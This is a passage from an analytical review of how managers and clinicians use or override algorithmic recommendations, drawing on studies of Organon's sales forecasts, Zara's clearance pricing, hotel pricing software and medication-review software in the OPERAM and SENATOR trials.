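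To isolate what the manager contributed, Franses and Legerstee calculated the relative adjustment by subtracting only λ times the model's forecast from the manager's forecast, then dividing the absolute result by the model's forecast. In month 2, Clara's adjustment is 130 − 0.4 × 120 = 82, or 68% of the model's forecast, although she changed that forecast by only 8%. Over the three months, her relative adjustment averages 0.70, but her forecasts differ from the model's by an average of 11%. The median of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that managers typically changed forecasts by 79%.

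The same formula probably explains why the studies seem to disagree about how often managers adjusted upwards. In the 2007 report, the average share of positive adjustments is 90%. In month 3 Clara forecasts 138, below the model's 140, but the formula gives her an adjustment of +82. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009), also by Franses and Legerstee, compares the two forecasts directly. Managers were above the model in 56% of forecasts one month ahead and in 50% of those twelve months ahead. In *Properties of expert adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009), Franses and Legerstee also report an upward tendency, which they later described as slight. The 56% is the figure to use for how often managers raised a forecast.

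The size of the changes is easier to interpret in the 2011 study of forecast quality, which uses the percentage distance between the two forecasts. Franses and Legerstee fitted a mixture of bell curves to the logarithm of this distance. About 85% of combinations were in a group with a typical distance of 25%, 14% were in a group at about 90%, and the remaining 1% were outliers at roughly 1,600%. Six months ahead, 93% of combinations were in a group at about 28% and 7% were in a group at about 177%. Combinations with large distances tended to have a λ further from 1, more upward changes, and changes that persisted from month to month.

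These groups don't prove that there were two kinds of manager, because a mixture of bell curves can also fit a single lopsided distribution, and one manager often handled several product categories. Still, the size of the interventions varied enormously between parts of the company.

### Whether managers used the model at all

Youssef Boulaksil and Franses surveyed the managers in *Experts' stated behavior* (2009). Of the 42 who responded, 20 said they used the model's forecast as a starting point and 22 said they did not. According to Franses and Legerstee's summary, the first group preferred small changes and thought the model usually had the trend right but missed recent events in their country. The second group thought it persistently left out important variables. Their forecasts tended to be far from the model's and more often above it.

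*Do experts incorporate statistical model forecasts and should they?* found less evidence that managers ignored the model. It covers 7,250 series of forecasts, one for each product and forecast horizon, in 36 countries. In about 37% of the series, the manager's forecast probably moved one-for-one with the model's. The rest were split almost evenly between series where the manager's forecast moved more than the model's and series where it moved less, and in only a few did it barely move with the model's. Legerstee and colleagues concluded that almost all managers took some account of the model.

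They tried to rule out coincidental agreement by using the model's latest known error as an instrument, meaning a variable that shifts the model's forecast but affects the manager's forecast only through the model. This worked imperfectly because, in about 40% of the series, the instrument was noticeably correlated with the part of the manager's forecast that the model left unexplained. A manager who sees that the software was far off last month may well react to that error directly.

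The survey has the opposite weakness, since it depends on what managers were willing to say about themselves, and they also described themselves as confident forecasters. Some of the 22 may have looked at the model more than they admitted, and some may have reached similar numbers without it, so these data can't show how many ignored it.

### Adding information without improving accuracy

A manager's changes can contain useful information and still make forecasts worse. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 100 boxes for a month in which the manager knows a hospital will place a large order. The manager raises the forecast to 140, and sales turn out to be 110. If this happens regularly, the manager's changes are a good guide to when sales will exceed the model's forecast, even though the manager's error of 30 boxes is larger than the model's error of 10.

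Franses and Legerstee first tested whether the managers' adjustments helped to explain sales beyond what the model's forecasts explained. They regressed actual sales on the model's forecast and the manager's adjustment. One month ahead, the adjustment's contribution was significantly positive in 85 of the 171 combinations, significantly negative in 12 and not significant in 74. If the adjustments had contained no information, a test at the usual 5% level would have produced about four significant results in each direction. So managers in many country offices clearly had information that the model lacked. This may also be true in some of the 74 combinations without a significant result, because each product had at most 23 usable months, which makes effects harder to detect. Six months ahead, the results were similar, with 75 positive, 10 negative and 79 not significant.

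The managers did less well on the test of accuracy, which used the root mean squared prediction error. This measure squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so a few large errors count heavily. On average, the managers did worse than the model at both horizons. The average loss one month ahead was more than four times the median because some combinations did extremely badly. (A table in the 2007 report by Franses and Legerstee labels the difference as if the managers had done better, but the text clearly states that they did worse.) *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) concluded that the managers' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. It found that the managers gave too much weight to their own contribution.

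If that is right, keeping only part of each change should help:

final forecast = model's forecast + w × (manager's forecast − model's forecast)

In the hospital example, a weight w of 0.25 gives 110. A weight of 0.5 gives 120, which is as wrong as the model's forecast. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2011), Franses and Legerstee found that giving the managers' adjustments less weight made their forecasts more accurate. The unadjusted model forecasts were more accurate than the managers' at every horizon, but the gap was smallest at distant horizons. Managers overweighted their own views most at the six-month horizon, which mattered most to them. Organon's head office had told the researchers that this horizon was important for planning supplies, so the managers may have intervened most where they thought a mistake would be most serious.

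### Where the local manager beat the model

*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* shows most clearly how the value of intervention varied by country. For each of 37 countries and twelve forecast horizons, Franses and Legerstee tried 21 ways of mixing the two forecasts, from the manager's alone to the model's alone in steps of 5%. A mixture was best in 89% of cases. This is weaker evidence for mixing than it appears, because they chose each weight using the same sales they then judged it by, and the best of 21 weights will rarely be exactly 0 or 1.

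One month ahead, the best weight on the model averaged 0.51, but it was 0 in two countries and 1 in two others. In 25 of the 37 countries it lay between 0.25 and 0.75. In some countries the best weight changed little across the twelve horizons. It was always at least 0.9 in one country and always between 0.45 and 0.55 in another. It changed much more in a third, where the manager's forecast alone was best up to five months ahead, but a mixture with 85% of the weight on the model was best at eleven and twelve months. The horizons largely cover the same months of sales, so twelve similar results for one country are not independent.

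These weights also indicate which forecast was more accurate, because the best mixture gives two forecasts equal weight when their squared errors are equally large and gives a more accurate forecast more than half. By that reasoning, the manager was more accurate one month ahead in 15 countries and the model in 18, with four too close to call. A head office would therefore have lost accuracy in at least 15 countries whether it imposed the model everywhere or always deferred to local managers.

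This result is more favorable to the managers than the 2010 article's, perhaps partly because the studies count errors differently. The mixing study pools all of a country's products, measured in units sold, so the best sellers dominate the result. A manager who forecast the main product well and twenty minor ones badly could still score well overall. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) argue that many error measures are generally unsuited to judging adjustments of this kind because of peculiarities in demand data. Comparing offices on a single accuracy score would therefore be unwise.

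The managers may also have wanted more than accuracy. Legerstee (2012), in *Evaluating Econometric Models and Expert Intuition*, found that they behaved as if forecasting too little was worse than forecasting too much. That would be reasonable if running out of a medicine costs more than holding spare stock, and a measure that penalises both errors equally would count a deliberate safety margin as a mistake. But the mixing study's figures imply that 41% of upward changes one month ahead moved the forecast further from actual sales, compared with 33% of downward ones. The model's forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low, so the managers had no general shortfall to correct. If Organon had kept its safety margin separate from the forecast, it would have been possible to tell caution from optimism.

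### A country or its manager

Legerstee and colleagues allowed for product category, average sales, the volatility of sales and the forecast horizon, and still found that the country was often significantly related to how managers used the model. This is the nearest thing in the Organon data to a site effect. But each of the 36 countries had only one manager, so the effect may belong to the person, and Legerstee and colleagues treated the result as a way of identifying managers who needed feedback. (When Organon later gave some managers feedback and training, their forecasts moved closer to the model's and became more accurate.)

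Some evidence suggests that managers' personal characteristics affected their adjustments. Legerstee and Franses (2007), in *Competence and confidence effects in experts' forecast adjustments*, found that younger and older managers made larger adjustments than middle-aged ones, and that women adjusted less than men unless they had more experience. In the mixing study, the best weight for a manager's one-month forecast was highest at about age 40. Age and how often managers moved the forecast in the wrong direction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in this weight between countries. The frequency of wrong-direction adjustments is itself a measure of performance, so it does little to explain why some managers did better. Gender, years in the job and the number of products made no detectable difference. At horizons of six to eight months, none of the characteristics helped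 explain the best weight. The study covered only 37 countries and tested several variables, so even the result for age needs confirmation.

Habit is another personal influence. In *Properties of expert adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee found that a manager's earlier adjustments had about three times as much weight as the model's past errors in predicting the next adjustment. In *Dynamics of expert adjustment to model-based forecast* (2007), they found that the direction of adjustments also tended to persist, so a manager who raised forecasts last month was likely to raise them again, whether or not the model had been too low.

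It is less certain how predictable the managers were. The 2007 report gives an average R², the share of variation explained, of 0.51 for one-month forecasts. Random numbers would give about 0.5, because the regressions use at least nine explanatory variables and have at most 19 usable months per product, as some variables look back six months. The coefficients on a manager's own past adjustments are better evidence of habit. They added up to 0.46 on average, while random numbers would have put the sum near zero.

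Managers could also have behaved differently because their work differed. Two of the countries in the 2007 report had only four products each, while one had 85. Everyone used the same software, but it would have made larger errors in a country where a few hospitals buy in bulk than in one with steady pharmacy sales, so managers with bulk buyers would have had more to correct. Adjusting for volatility removes some of this difference, but it can't account for what managers knew in advance about large orders or new regulations, because Organon's data don't record why they changed the forecasts.

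The studies identify countries only by number, so outsiders can't test whether forecasters in countries with similar health systems or languages behaved alike. A few countries had two forecasters, and comparing them could have shown how much colleagues in the same country differ, but Franses and Legerstee averaged each pair's characteristics.

### Results from other companies

The managers' poor accuracy at Organon does not seem typical of forecasters. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). According to Legerstee and colleagues' summary, adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Forecasters there also raised forecasts more often than they lowered them, and the raised forecasts tended to be too high, so the upward tendency seems more common than the loss of accuracy.

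Fildes and colleagues found that large changes to the model's forecasts went with better forecasts, whereas the 2011 study of forecast quality at Organon linked them to larger errors. But the Organon study measured the managers' errors without comparing them with the model's. Forecasts for a product with erratic sales can have large changes and large errors even if the changes improved them.

The 2007 report compares the two forecasts and links larger adjustments to worse results. Its claim that some very large adjustments were beneficial has weak support. For forecasts one month ahead, the fitted curve turns upwards only above a relative adjustment of about 13, while the median is 0.79 and the highest value is 24.3. A few extreme combinations could have produced that upturn. The results are therefore a reason to be suspicious of large adjustments at Organon, but other companies should check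 their own records before restricting them.

De Bruijn and Franses (2017), in *Heterogeneous Forecast Adjustment*, developed a method for finding hidden groups of people who forecast in similar ways. They applied it to a new database, separate from the original Organon data, and found two clear clusters there too. If both kinds of forecaster work in the same country, the country's average describes neither of them well, and replacing one manager could completely change a small office's figures.

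Sroginis (2021) writes in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* that expert judgement remains crucial in forecasting despite advances in statistical methods. However, people usually adjust forecasts outside the forecasting software, so other companies may also have the changed numbers but no record of the reasons. An office where managers know about the next big order can then look the same in the data as one where they are merely optimistic, until the sales figures arrive.

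## Price recommendations and Zara's country managers

At Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, one manager per country sets the prices in clearance sales. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how often these managers followed software's price recommendations. Organon's sales figures eventually showed which forecast was better, but no such figures exist for a recommended price that a manager rejected.

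Zara holds two clearance sales a year, which usually last 10 to 12 weeks. Every week the country manager decides whether to cut the price of each category, a set of similar items sold at one price, such as basic skirts at €19.99. Prices can't go up during the sale, and once two categories reach the same price, they must share a price for the rest of the sale.

### The old rule and the new system

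Before the system arrived, managers worked from a weekly report that showed how long the stock in each category would last at the current rate of sales. If a category's stock would outlast the sale, they usually cut the price. They also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. Zara had no official target, but managers generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

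The system forecasts demand at each possible price and looks for the prices that will bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale, even if some stock is left. Suppose a country has 100 skirts and six weeks to go. At €20 it would sell 70 of them, and at €12 all 100. The stock would last more than eight weeks at €20, so the old rule calls for a price cut. The system would keep the price at €20, because selling 70 skirts at that price brings in €1,400, while selling all 100 at €12 brings in €1,200.

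Each week, managers received a recommended price and a revenue forecast for every category. They could enter a different price, and the system would recalculate the forecast. Their pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) reports a trial in Belgium and Ireland in early 2009. The system recommended prices for 12 of 20 groups of women's clothes in Belgium and for the other eight in Ireland, while staff priced the rest the old way. Using other western European countries as a baseline, Caro and Gallien estimated that the system raised clearance revenue by about 6%. The estimate falls to about 5.3% if it includes one Irish product group for which staff had repeatedly overruled the system.

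### Zara's own shops and its franchises

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's data cover seven sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013, with 374,366 observations from the same 20 groups of clothes. The number of countries grew from 56 to 84 as Zara expanded. Their main analysis uses only the first sale, before Zara changed what managers saw on the screen. Zara owned all or most of the shops in 34 of the 56 countries, and franchise companies owned the shops in the other 22.

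| Winter 2010 sale | Own-store countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Average distance from the recommended price, all decisions | 11.6% | 17.2% |

The whole gap between own-store and franchise managers comes from price cuts. Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving alone, and franchise managers did so more often. The two groups differed much less in the size of their overrides. Dividing the average distance by the override rate gives a typical override of about 30% of the recommended price in own-store countries and 32% in franchise countries.

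As with Organon's forecasts, some of the agreement is probably coincidence, because the median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged and Zara uses only a fixed list of prices ending in .99.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In a regression that controls for managers' experience with the system and the number of shops in the country, franchise countries are still 13.6 percentage points lower (standard error 2.9 points). The number of shops made almost no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that franchise managers overrode more because the system forecasts badly in small markets.

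Slow-selling stock probably doesn't explain the gap either. For each additional week that stock would last, the chance of an override rose by 0.91 percentage points in own-store countries and 0.98 in franchise countries. If those effects are roughly constant, a gap of 14.6 points would require franchise stock to last about 15 weeks longer on average, which is more time than the sale itself lasts.

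Own-store and franchise managers worked under different conditions. Own-store managers had to use the tool but could overrule it, while franchise managers could ignore it. Own-store managers all made their decisions at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where they could compare experiences and notice who was following the system. Franchise managers decided separately at their own companies, with support from a representative at headquarters. Only own-store managers had helped improve the tool's screen.

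These data can't separate the causes, because they always occur together. To measure the effect of sitting together, Zara would need some own-store managers who worked abroad, or some franchise managers at headquarters. To measure the effect of making the tool mandatory, it would have to require only some franchises to use it. An easier comparison might already be possible, since some franchise companies run stores in several countries. If countries under the same company resembled one another much more than they resembled other franchise countries, the company would probably matter more than the country.

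Ownership may also change which price is best. A franchise company that has to dispose of its own leftover clothes could reasonably cut prices earlier than a system that maximises revenue would. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say that mismatched costs or incentives did not drive the overrides. The managers were paid according to revenue, which supports the claim about their own incentives but doesn't establish what leftover stock costs their companies.

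Managers' decisions can also make the system's advice diverge between countries. Caro and Gallien's forecasts start from earlier seasons and adjust to each country's actual sales. A manager who cuts prices early therefore gives the system different evidence about customers than one who waits. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of theoretical research, notes more generally that overrides affect both today's price and what the algorithm learns for later ones.

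### Opposite responses to workload

At the start of the winter 2010 sale, managers had over 200 categories to price, or about ten in each product group. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had two competing predictions for groups with more categories. Managers might return to their old habit of merging categories, which would mean more overrides, or they might leave the pricing to the system.

Among own-store managers, each additional category in a group raised the chance of overriding a recommendation by 2.6 percentage points and moved their prices further from the recommended ones. Among franchise managers, each additional category lowered the chance by 1.5 percentage points and had no clear effect on the size of overrides. The franchise result is statistically weaker, so it is safer to conclude that the two groups responded differently than that franchise managers left more pricing decisions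 to the system.

The regression compares each country's decisions with other decisions in the same country, so permanent differences between countries can't produce this result. The explanation is more speculative. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that own-store managers, with colleagues around them, felt a need to prove themselves when the task got harder. Franchise managers didn't have those colleagues around them, so they may not have felt that need, and they may have seen the tool as meant for complicated cases. Nobody measured either motive. Part of the own-store effect may also be mechanical, because a manager can only merge categories by changing at least one price, and there are more chances to merge when there are more categories.

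Workload can therefore change the apparent difference between sites. Each extra category narrowed the gap between the two groups by about 4 points. If that rate held, the gap would almost disappear in product groups with three or four more categories than average. An auditor who sampled only those product groups could conclude that ownership and location made no difference.

### Two changes to the screen

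Zara's designers had modelled the system's screen on the old weekly reports, so it still prominently showed stock and how long it would last. In summer 2011 they added the figure the system was designed to maximise, which is clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. Stock worth €100,000 at full price that brings in €50,000 scores 50. Adding this figure did not significantly change how often franchise managers followed the recommendations.

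In summer 2012, Zara added a comparison of each manager's score with their score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' acceptance rate, initially 46.4%, then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of own-store managers. By winter 2013, acceptance rates in franchise countries were close to those in own-store countries.

Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so no group went without them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used own-store managers as the comparison because those managers had asked for the changes and helped design them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* adds that own-store managers were considering the revenue score before it appeared on the screen. If the new display also led own-store managers to follow the system more, the 9.5 points understate the display's effect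 on franchises. The figure overstates that effect if franchise managers were catching up for other reasons, such as pressure from headquarters. The researchers call these results preliminary.

The increase was largest among the franchise managers who had followed the system least. The rate rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter and 5.5 in the second, did not change in the third, and fell by 4.7 in the highest. The display seems to have made sites more alike, but some of the convergence would probably have happened anyway, because managers with an unusually high or low rate in one period tend to have a more ordinary one in the next. The first change, which had no average effect, was also followed by a fall of 16 points in the top quarter. However, this tendency can't explain the average rise of 9.5 points.

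### Habit or local knowledge

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think that managers overrode the system mainly because they were still using the old rule. Several results fit this explanation. Managers overrode more when stock would last longer, the measure they had watched under the old rule. When they deviated, they typically used one fewer category than the system recommended. The old rule could also explain the overrides that set a higher price, since a manager who expected to sell out would see no reason for the price cut the system recommended.

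The second screen change is probably the best evidence that managers overrode recommendations out of habit. Last year's score contains nothing new about this week's weather or a competitor's prices, so managers who had been overriding because of such local knowledge should have continued, but franchise managers overrode less. But the comparison with last year also shows managers how headquarters might judge them, and some may have given up useful overrides along with bad ones.

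The link with stock is hard to interpret because clothes that sell slowly may be the ones for which the system has overestimated demand, and a local manager may know why. In the Irish trial, staff overruled the system on one product group, and its forecast for the prices they chose was 35% too high. They then distrusted its recommendations for that group and kept using their own prices. They did this because they had seen the system make a large error and expected it to make more, not because of an old habit or knowledge of Irish shoppers.

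In the Belgian and Irish trial, the system's prices did better on average than the old process, but some overrides could still have been improvements. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more earned less revenue. Unpopular clothes could explain both the deviations and the lower revenue, since they bring in little money and also prompt managers to cut prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca accept that their data can't prove which bias was at work. Habit probably explains a good part of the overrides, but the study can't show how large a part.

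Managers who are free to set prices don't necessarily use their local knowledge well, even when there is no system to overrule. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. The managers began to do so after two months and tended to raise prices, whereas Zara's managers mostly cut them. According to Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024), the chain was a large one in China, and letting managers set prices did not necessarily increase revenue.

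### Hotel managers who copy advice they may distrust

Zara managers' disagreements with the system are hard to explain, and hotel managers' agreement with price recommendations may also be misleading. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine family-run hotels that buy price recommendations from an outside company in Europe. Eight were in resorts and one was in a city, and each had about 50 rooms. The data cover about 14 months per hotel and include almost 6 million daily observations of prices and recommendations, along with some 60,000 bookings.

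The recommended price for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly in 84% of cases, and in 95% of cases when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Accepting the recommendation took one click, while entering a different price meant opening another screen.

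Managers who set their own price moved it by only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention is costly for the manager and free for the algorithm. It works as follows:

1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation, and can leave the price alone at no cost.
2. If she looks more closely, she spends some effort and recalls something relevant about the room or the date.
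3. She then either copies the recommendation or spends more effort working out a price of her own.

The company that designs the algorithm would like managers to update prices more often, because it advertises its customers' revenue gains. It can get their attention by exaggerating its recommendations. For example, it might recommend raising a price by €12 when its information justifies only €10. Managers expect this and discount the advice when they work out their own price, but on a busy day, accepting a €2 error can be better than spending time on the calculation. A large recommended change gets even busy managers to look at the price, and they are the most likely to copy the recommendation.

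Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations are exaggerated by a factor of 1.2 across all hotels. Their introduction gives a range of 1.05 to 1.5 for individual hotels, but the figures in their table give a range of 1.08 to 1.67. The model predicts more exaggeration where managers are slower to act, so reviewers' habits at a site could change the recommendations they receive.

Nobody observed the exaggeration directly, and the estimate depends on assuming that the company and the managers respond optimally to each other. A manager who simply dislikes large price changes would also pass on only part of a recommendation, even without suspecting exaggeration. The evidence that attention is scarce is stronger. One hotel made 47% of its price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays, although the recommendations did not follow that pattern. On days when managers accepted recommendations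 for whole weeks of arrivals, they changed about 118 prices on average, compared with 73 on other days when they made changes.

In the model, managers have access to more useful information than the algorithm but seldom find using it worth the effort. Garcia and colleagues calculate that the present arrangement avoids only 1% to 3% of the losses a hotel would have if it never changed its prices. Letting the algorithm set prices would avoid 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that human review can bring very little benefit even when the rate of copying is high.

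Inaction raises the acceptance rate at Zara and lowers it at the hotels. Zara's system usually recommended no change, so a manager who did nothing would mostly appear to agree. At the hotels, a manager who did nothing fell further behind the recommendation each time it moved. Inattention alone can't explain Zara's overrides, because managers had to act to disagree, whereas Organon's forecasters could differ from the model without looking at it.

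Garcia and colleagues cite the Zara study as showing, much like their own, that workload is a key factor in whether managers follow an algorithm. Only Zara's franchise managers fit that comparison well, because the managers of its own stores followed the system less when they had more prices to set.

### The spread between single countries and hotels

Neither study names its sites in the results, but the hotel study publishes far more about each one. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca plot each country as an unlabelled dot. The dots for franchise countries are widely scattered in winter 2010 but bunched together with those for own-store countries in winter 2013. They publish no table of countries, no estimate of how much of the variation is between countries, and none of the separate country terms from their regressions. As at Organon, such figures couldn't have separated a country's effect from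 its manager's anyway, because each country had only one manager.

Garcia and colleagues give the lowest, average and highest values across the nine hotels, and estimate their model for each hotel under a letter from A to I. Their main sample gives these ranges:

| | Lowest hotel | Average | Highest hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a price changes on a given day | 1.2% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| The same, when the recommendation has moved by at least 10% | 1.8% | 14.3% | 65.8% |
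| Price changes that copy the recommendation exactly | 75.7% | 84.0% | 89.4% |

In the full data, the share of price changes that copied the recommendation ranged from 49.7% to 92.5% across hotels, a gap of 43 points. The gap was 14 points in the main sample, which contains only prices that had initially matched the recommendation and so leaves out many cases where a manager had already chosen a different price. In that sample, the hotels look fairly similar in how often they copy the recommendation but very different in how readily they react to a large change.

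## Medication and diagnosis software in hospitals and clinics of several countries

OPERAM, the trial of medication reviews for older patients, names its four countries and gives an acceptance rate for each, whereas the studies of Organon, Zara and the hotels don't name their sites. Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency and acceptance of clinical decision support system-generated STOPP/START signals*, studied the first stage of these reviews, the screening of the software's signals. Country was the strongest predictor of acceptance, stronger than any patient characteristic they measured.

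### Four teams with the same software

OPERAM's patients were at least 70 years old, had three or more chronic conditions and regularly took five or more drugs. One hospital took part in each of Switzerland, Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands. The first stage of a review had three steps:

1. Staff established what the patient was taking and entered the drugs, diagnoses, laboratory results and symptoms into the software.
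2. The software checked this record against 110 rules based on the STOPP/START criteria and produced a signal for each drug that the patient should perhaps stop or start.
3. A physician and a pharmacist, who could read the patient's full medical file, accepted or rejected each signal.

All four teams trained with the same standard procedures. Each country had adapted two vaccine rules to its national vaccination programme, so Sallevelt and colleagues left those out.

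The software produced 5,080 signals for 826 patients, and the teams accepted 39% of them. To compare countries, Sallevelt and colleagues calculated the share of signals accepted for each patient and averaged these shares:

| | Switzerland | Belgium | Netherlands | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 399 | 132 | 203 | 92 |
| "Stop" signals accepted | 30.7% | 40.3% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| "Start" signals accepted | 31.3% | 42.9% | 39.1% | 57.5% |
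| Adjusted difference from Switzerland, "stop" | – | +4.2 points | +14.7 points | +26.8 points |
| Adjusted difference from Switzerland, "start" | – | +8.8 points | +2.3 points | +31.1 points |

The article reports the Dutch difference for "start" signals as −2.3, but the minus sign is probably a misprint, because the confidence interval runs from −7.1 to 11.6 and is centred on +2.3. This difference and the two Belgian ones are not statistically significant.

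Switzerland supplied almost half of the patients, so its results strongly affect the overall rate of 39%. If the four hospitals were weighted equally, the average would be about 45% for "stop" signals and 43% for "start" signals.

### How much the patients explain

The adjusted differences allow for patients' age, sex, number of conditions and drugs, falls, earlier hospital stays, kidney function and blood pressure, as well as type of ward and length of stay, among other things. Adjustment hardly changed Ireland's 27.7-point lead for "stop" signals and increased its 26.2-point lead for "start" signals. The Dutch lead for "stop" signals shrank from 20.8 points to 14.7, and the Belgian lead from 9.6 to 4.2. These patient and ward factors therefore seem to account for more than half of Belgium's difference from Switzerland but almost none of Ireland's.

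The number of conditions a patient had mattered more than any other patient characteristic. Teams accepted about 12 percentage points fewer "stop" signals for patients with more than nine conditions than for those with fewer than seven, perhaps because one illness often rules out the usual treatment for another. But the number of conditions recorded also depends on how thoroughly a hospital records diagnoses. The article's counts also conflict, since it gives a median of 11 conditions per patient but only about a third of the patients in the regression had more than nine. The adjustment for patient characteristics may therefore be too large or too small.

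The software flagged a similar share of patients in each country. Between 93% and 98% had at least one "stop" signal, and between 80% and 87% had at least one "start" signal. But the problems it flagged may have differed between countries, and the teams accepted signals for some problems far more often than for others. They accepted 76% of signals to start vitamin D in patients who were housebound, had fallen or had weakened bones, but only 2.5% of signals to start a strong opioid for pain. Differences in the problems flagged could therefore explain part of the gap between countries.

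The regression doesn't adjust for which rule produced a signal. But Sallevelt and colleagues' supplement gives how often each rule produced a signal in each country and how often those signals were accepted, so it should be possible to average each country's acceptance rates using the same weight for each rule and see how much of Ireland's lead remains.

Some rejections were unavoidable. When a patient took an opioid without a laxative, the software produced one signal to stop the opioid and another to start a laxative, and the team could accept only one. A hospital with many such patients would have a lower acceptance rate whatever its reviewers thought of the signals.

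### Whether the Irish team reviewed better

OPERAM can't show whether the Irish team accepted more good advice or more bad advice, because the teams didn't record why they rejected signals and nobody independently determined which signals were right. The designers intended the software to flag too much rather than too little, so a team that rejected most signals may have been doing its job well.

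Differences at this stage might also disappear once patients and attending doctors respond to the proposals. Suppose the Irish team passes on 58 of every 100 signals and patients and doctors agree to half of them, while the Swiss team passes on 31 and they agree to almost all of them. About 29 signals would then lead to a change in each country. The agreement rates in this example are invented. At the Dutch hospital, patients and doctors agreed to about 61% of the team's proposals, so roughly 32 of every 100 "stop" signals and 24 of every 100 "start" signals probably passed both stages.

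### Familiarity and staff turnover

The first version of the STOPP/START criteria came from Cork, where the Irish team worked. Sallevelt and colleagues think familiarity with the criteria may partly explain that team's high acceptance rate. They doubt it is the main reason, since doctors across Europe now use the criteria and all the teams had the same training. They think differences in the teams' clinical experience and turnover are a more likely explanation. The physician-pharmacist pairs changed more often in Switzerland than in the other countries.

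Turnover doesn't obviously lower acceptance, however. The Swiss rate is an average over many pairs, so it should usually lie nearer the middle than the rate of a single pair, but it was the lowest for both kinds of signal. For turnover to explain this, newcomers would have to reject more signals than experienced reviewers. That is plausible if they are wary of proposing changes to senior colleagues, but the study has no data on it. The Dutch results also count against turnover as the whole explanation, because one physician and one pharmacist did all the reviews there, yet after adjustment they accepted "start" signals about as often as the Swiss pairs did.

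Familiarity fits the Irish results better, because Ireland's lead was large for both kinds of signal. But people who know a set of rules well also know its weaknesses, and could just as easily reject more signals. Reviewers in the city where the criteria originated may also have trusted them more than the evidence about a particular patient warranted.

The Swiss records could help settle this. If acceptance rose as each pair gained experience and dropped when a new pair took over, turnover would be a good explanation. If two Swiss pairs often differed by 25 points, the 27-point gap between Bern and Cork would not need a hospital-level or country-level explanation.

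The results come from one hospital per country and one team per hospital at any time, so the Irish results reflect the decisions of a few people in Cork. The confidence interval for Ireland's lead in "stop" signals, 17 to 37 points, doesn't account for the possibility that another Irish team would have decided differently.

### Doctors who received the advice directly

SENATOR, a trial of similar software at six hospitals in Cork, Aberdeen, Reykjavik, Ghent, Madrid and Ancona, had no expert team to filter the output. Researchers put the software's report in the patient's record and told the attending doctors about it by email and by phone or in person. The doctors implemented only about 15% of the recommendations on average, and patients whose doctors received the reports had as many adverse drug reactions as those who received usual care.

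Dalton (2019), in *Factors affecting prescriber implementation of medication appropriateness recommendations in hospitalised older adults*, examined whether the doctors had been right to ignore so much of it. A pharmacist and a physician in Cork went back through the records of all 204 patients there who had received the software's advice, and rated the clinical relevance of 925 recommendations. The thesis also reports how many the doctors had implemented in each category:

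| Rated relevance | Recommendations | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful | 45 | 7% |
| None | 199 | 12% |
| Possibly low | 320 | 19% |
| Possibly important | 285 | 44% |
| Possibly very important | 76 | 70% |

Only the last two categories, 39% of the total, contained advice that the raters considered important. Many of the other recommendations came from rules that the software couldn't apply precisely. One criterion warns against beta-blockers for people with diabetes who often have low blood sugar, but the software issued the warning for every diabetic patient on a beta-blocker. A hospital with more diabetic patients would therefore receive more irrelevant warnings and would probably have a lower implementation rate, even if its doctors were no more sceptical of the software. Almost half of the potentially harmful recommendations were to start aspirin or a similar drug, which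 could cause bleeding in a patient who already took an anticoagulant.

These figures allow estimates of h and f, the shares of wrong and right recommendations that reviewers override. If the two highest categories count as right and the rest as wrong, Cork's doctors declined 84% of the wrong recommendations and 51% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a threshold of about −0.5. The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they did not follow half of the important advice. Doctors who never read a report would decline everything in it, which raises both shares, so those who did read the reports may have judged the recommendations better than these numbers suggest.

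The ratings are not very reliable. When three pharmacists and three physicians separately rated the recommendations for 20 of the patients, their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two original raters both worked in Cork and knew the criteria well, so raters from Madrid or Reykjavik might have judged the recommendations differently.

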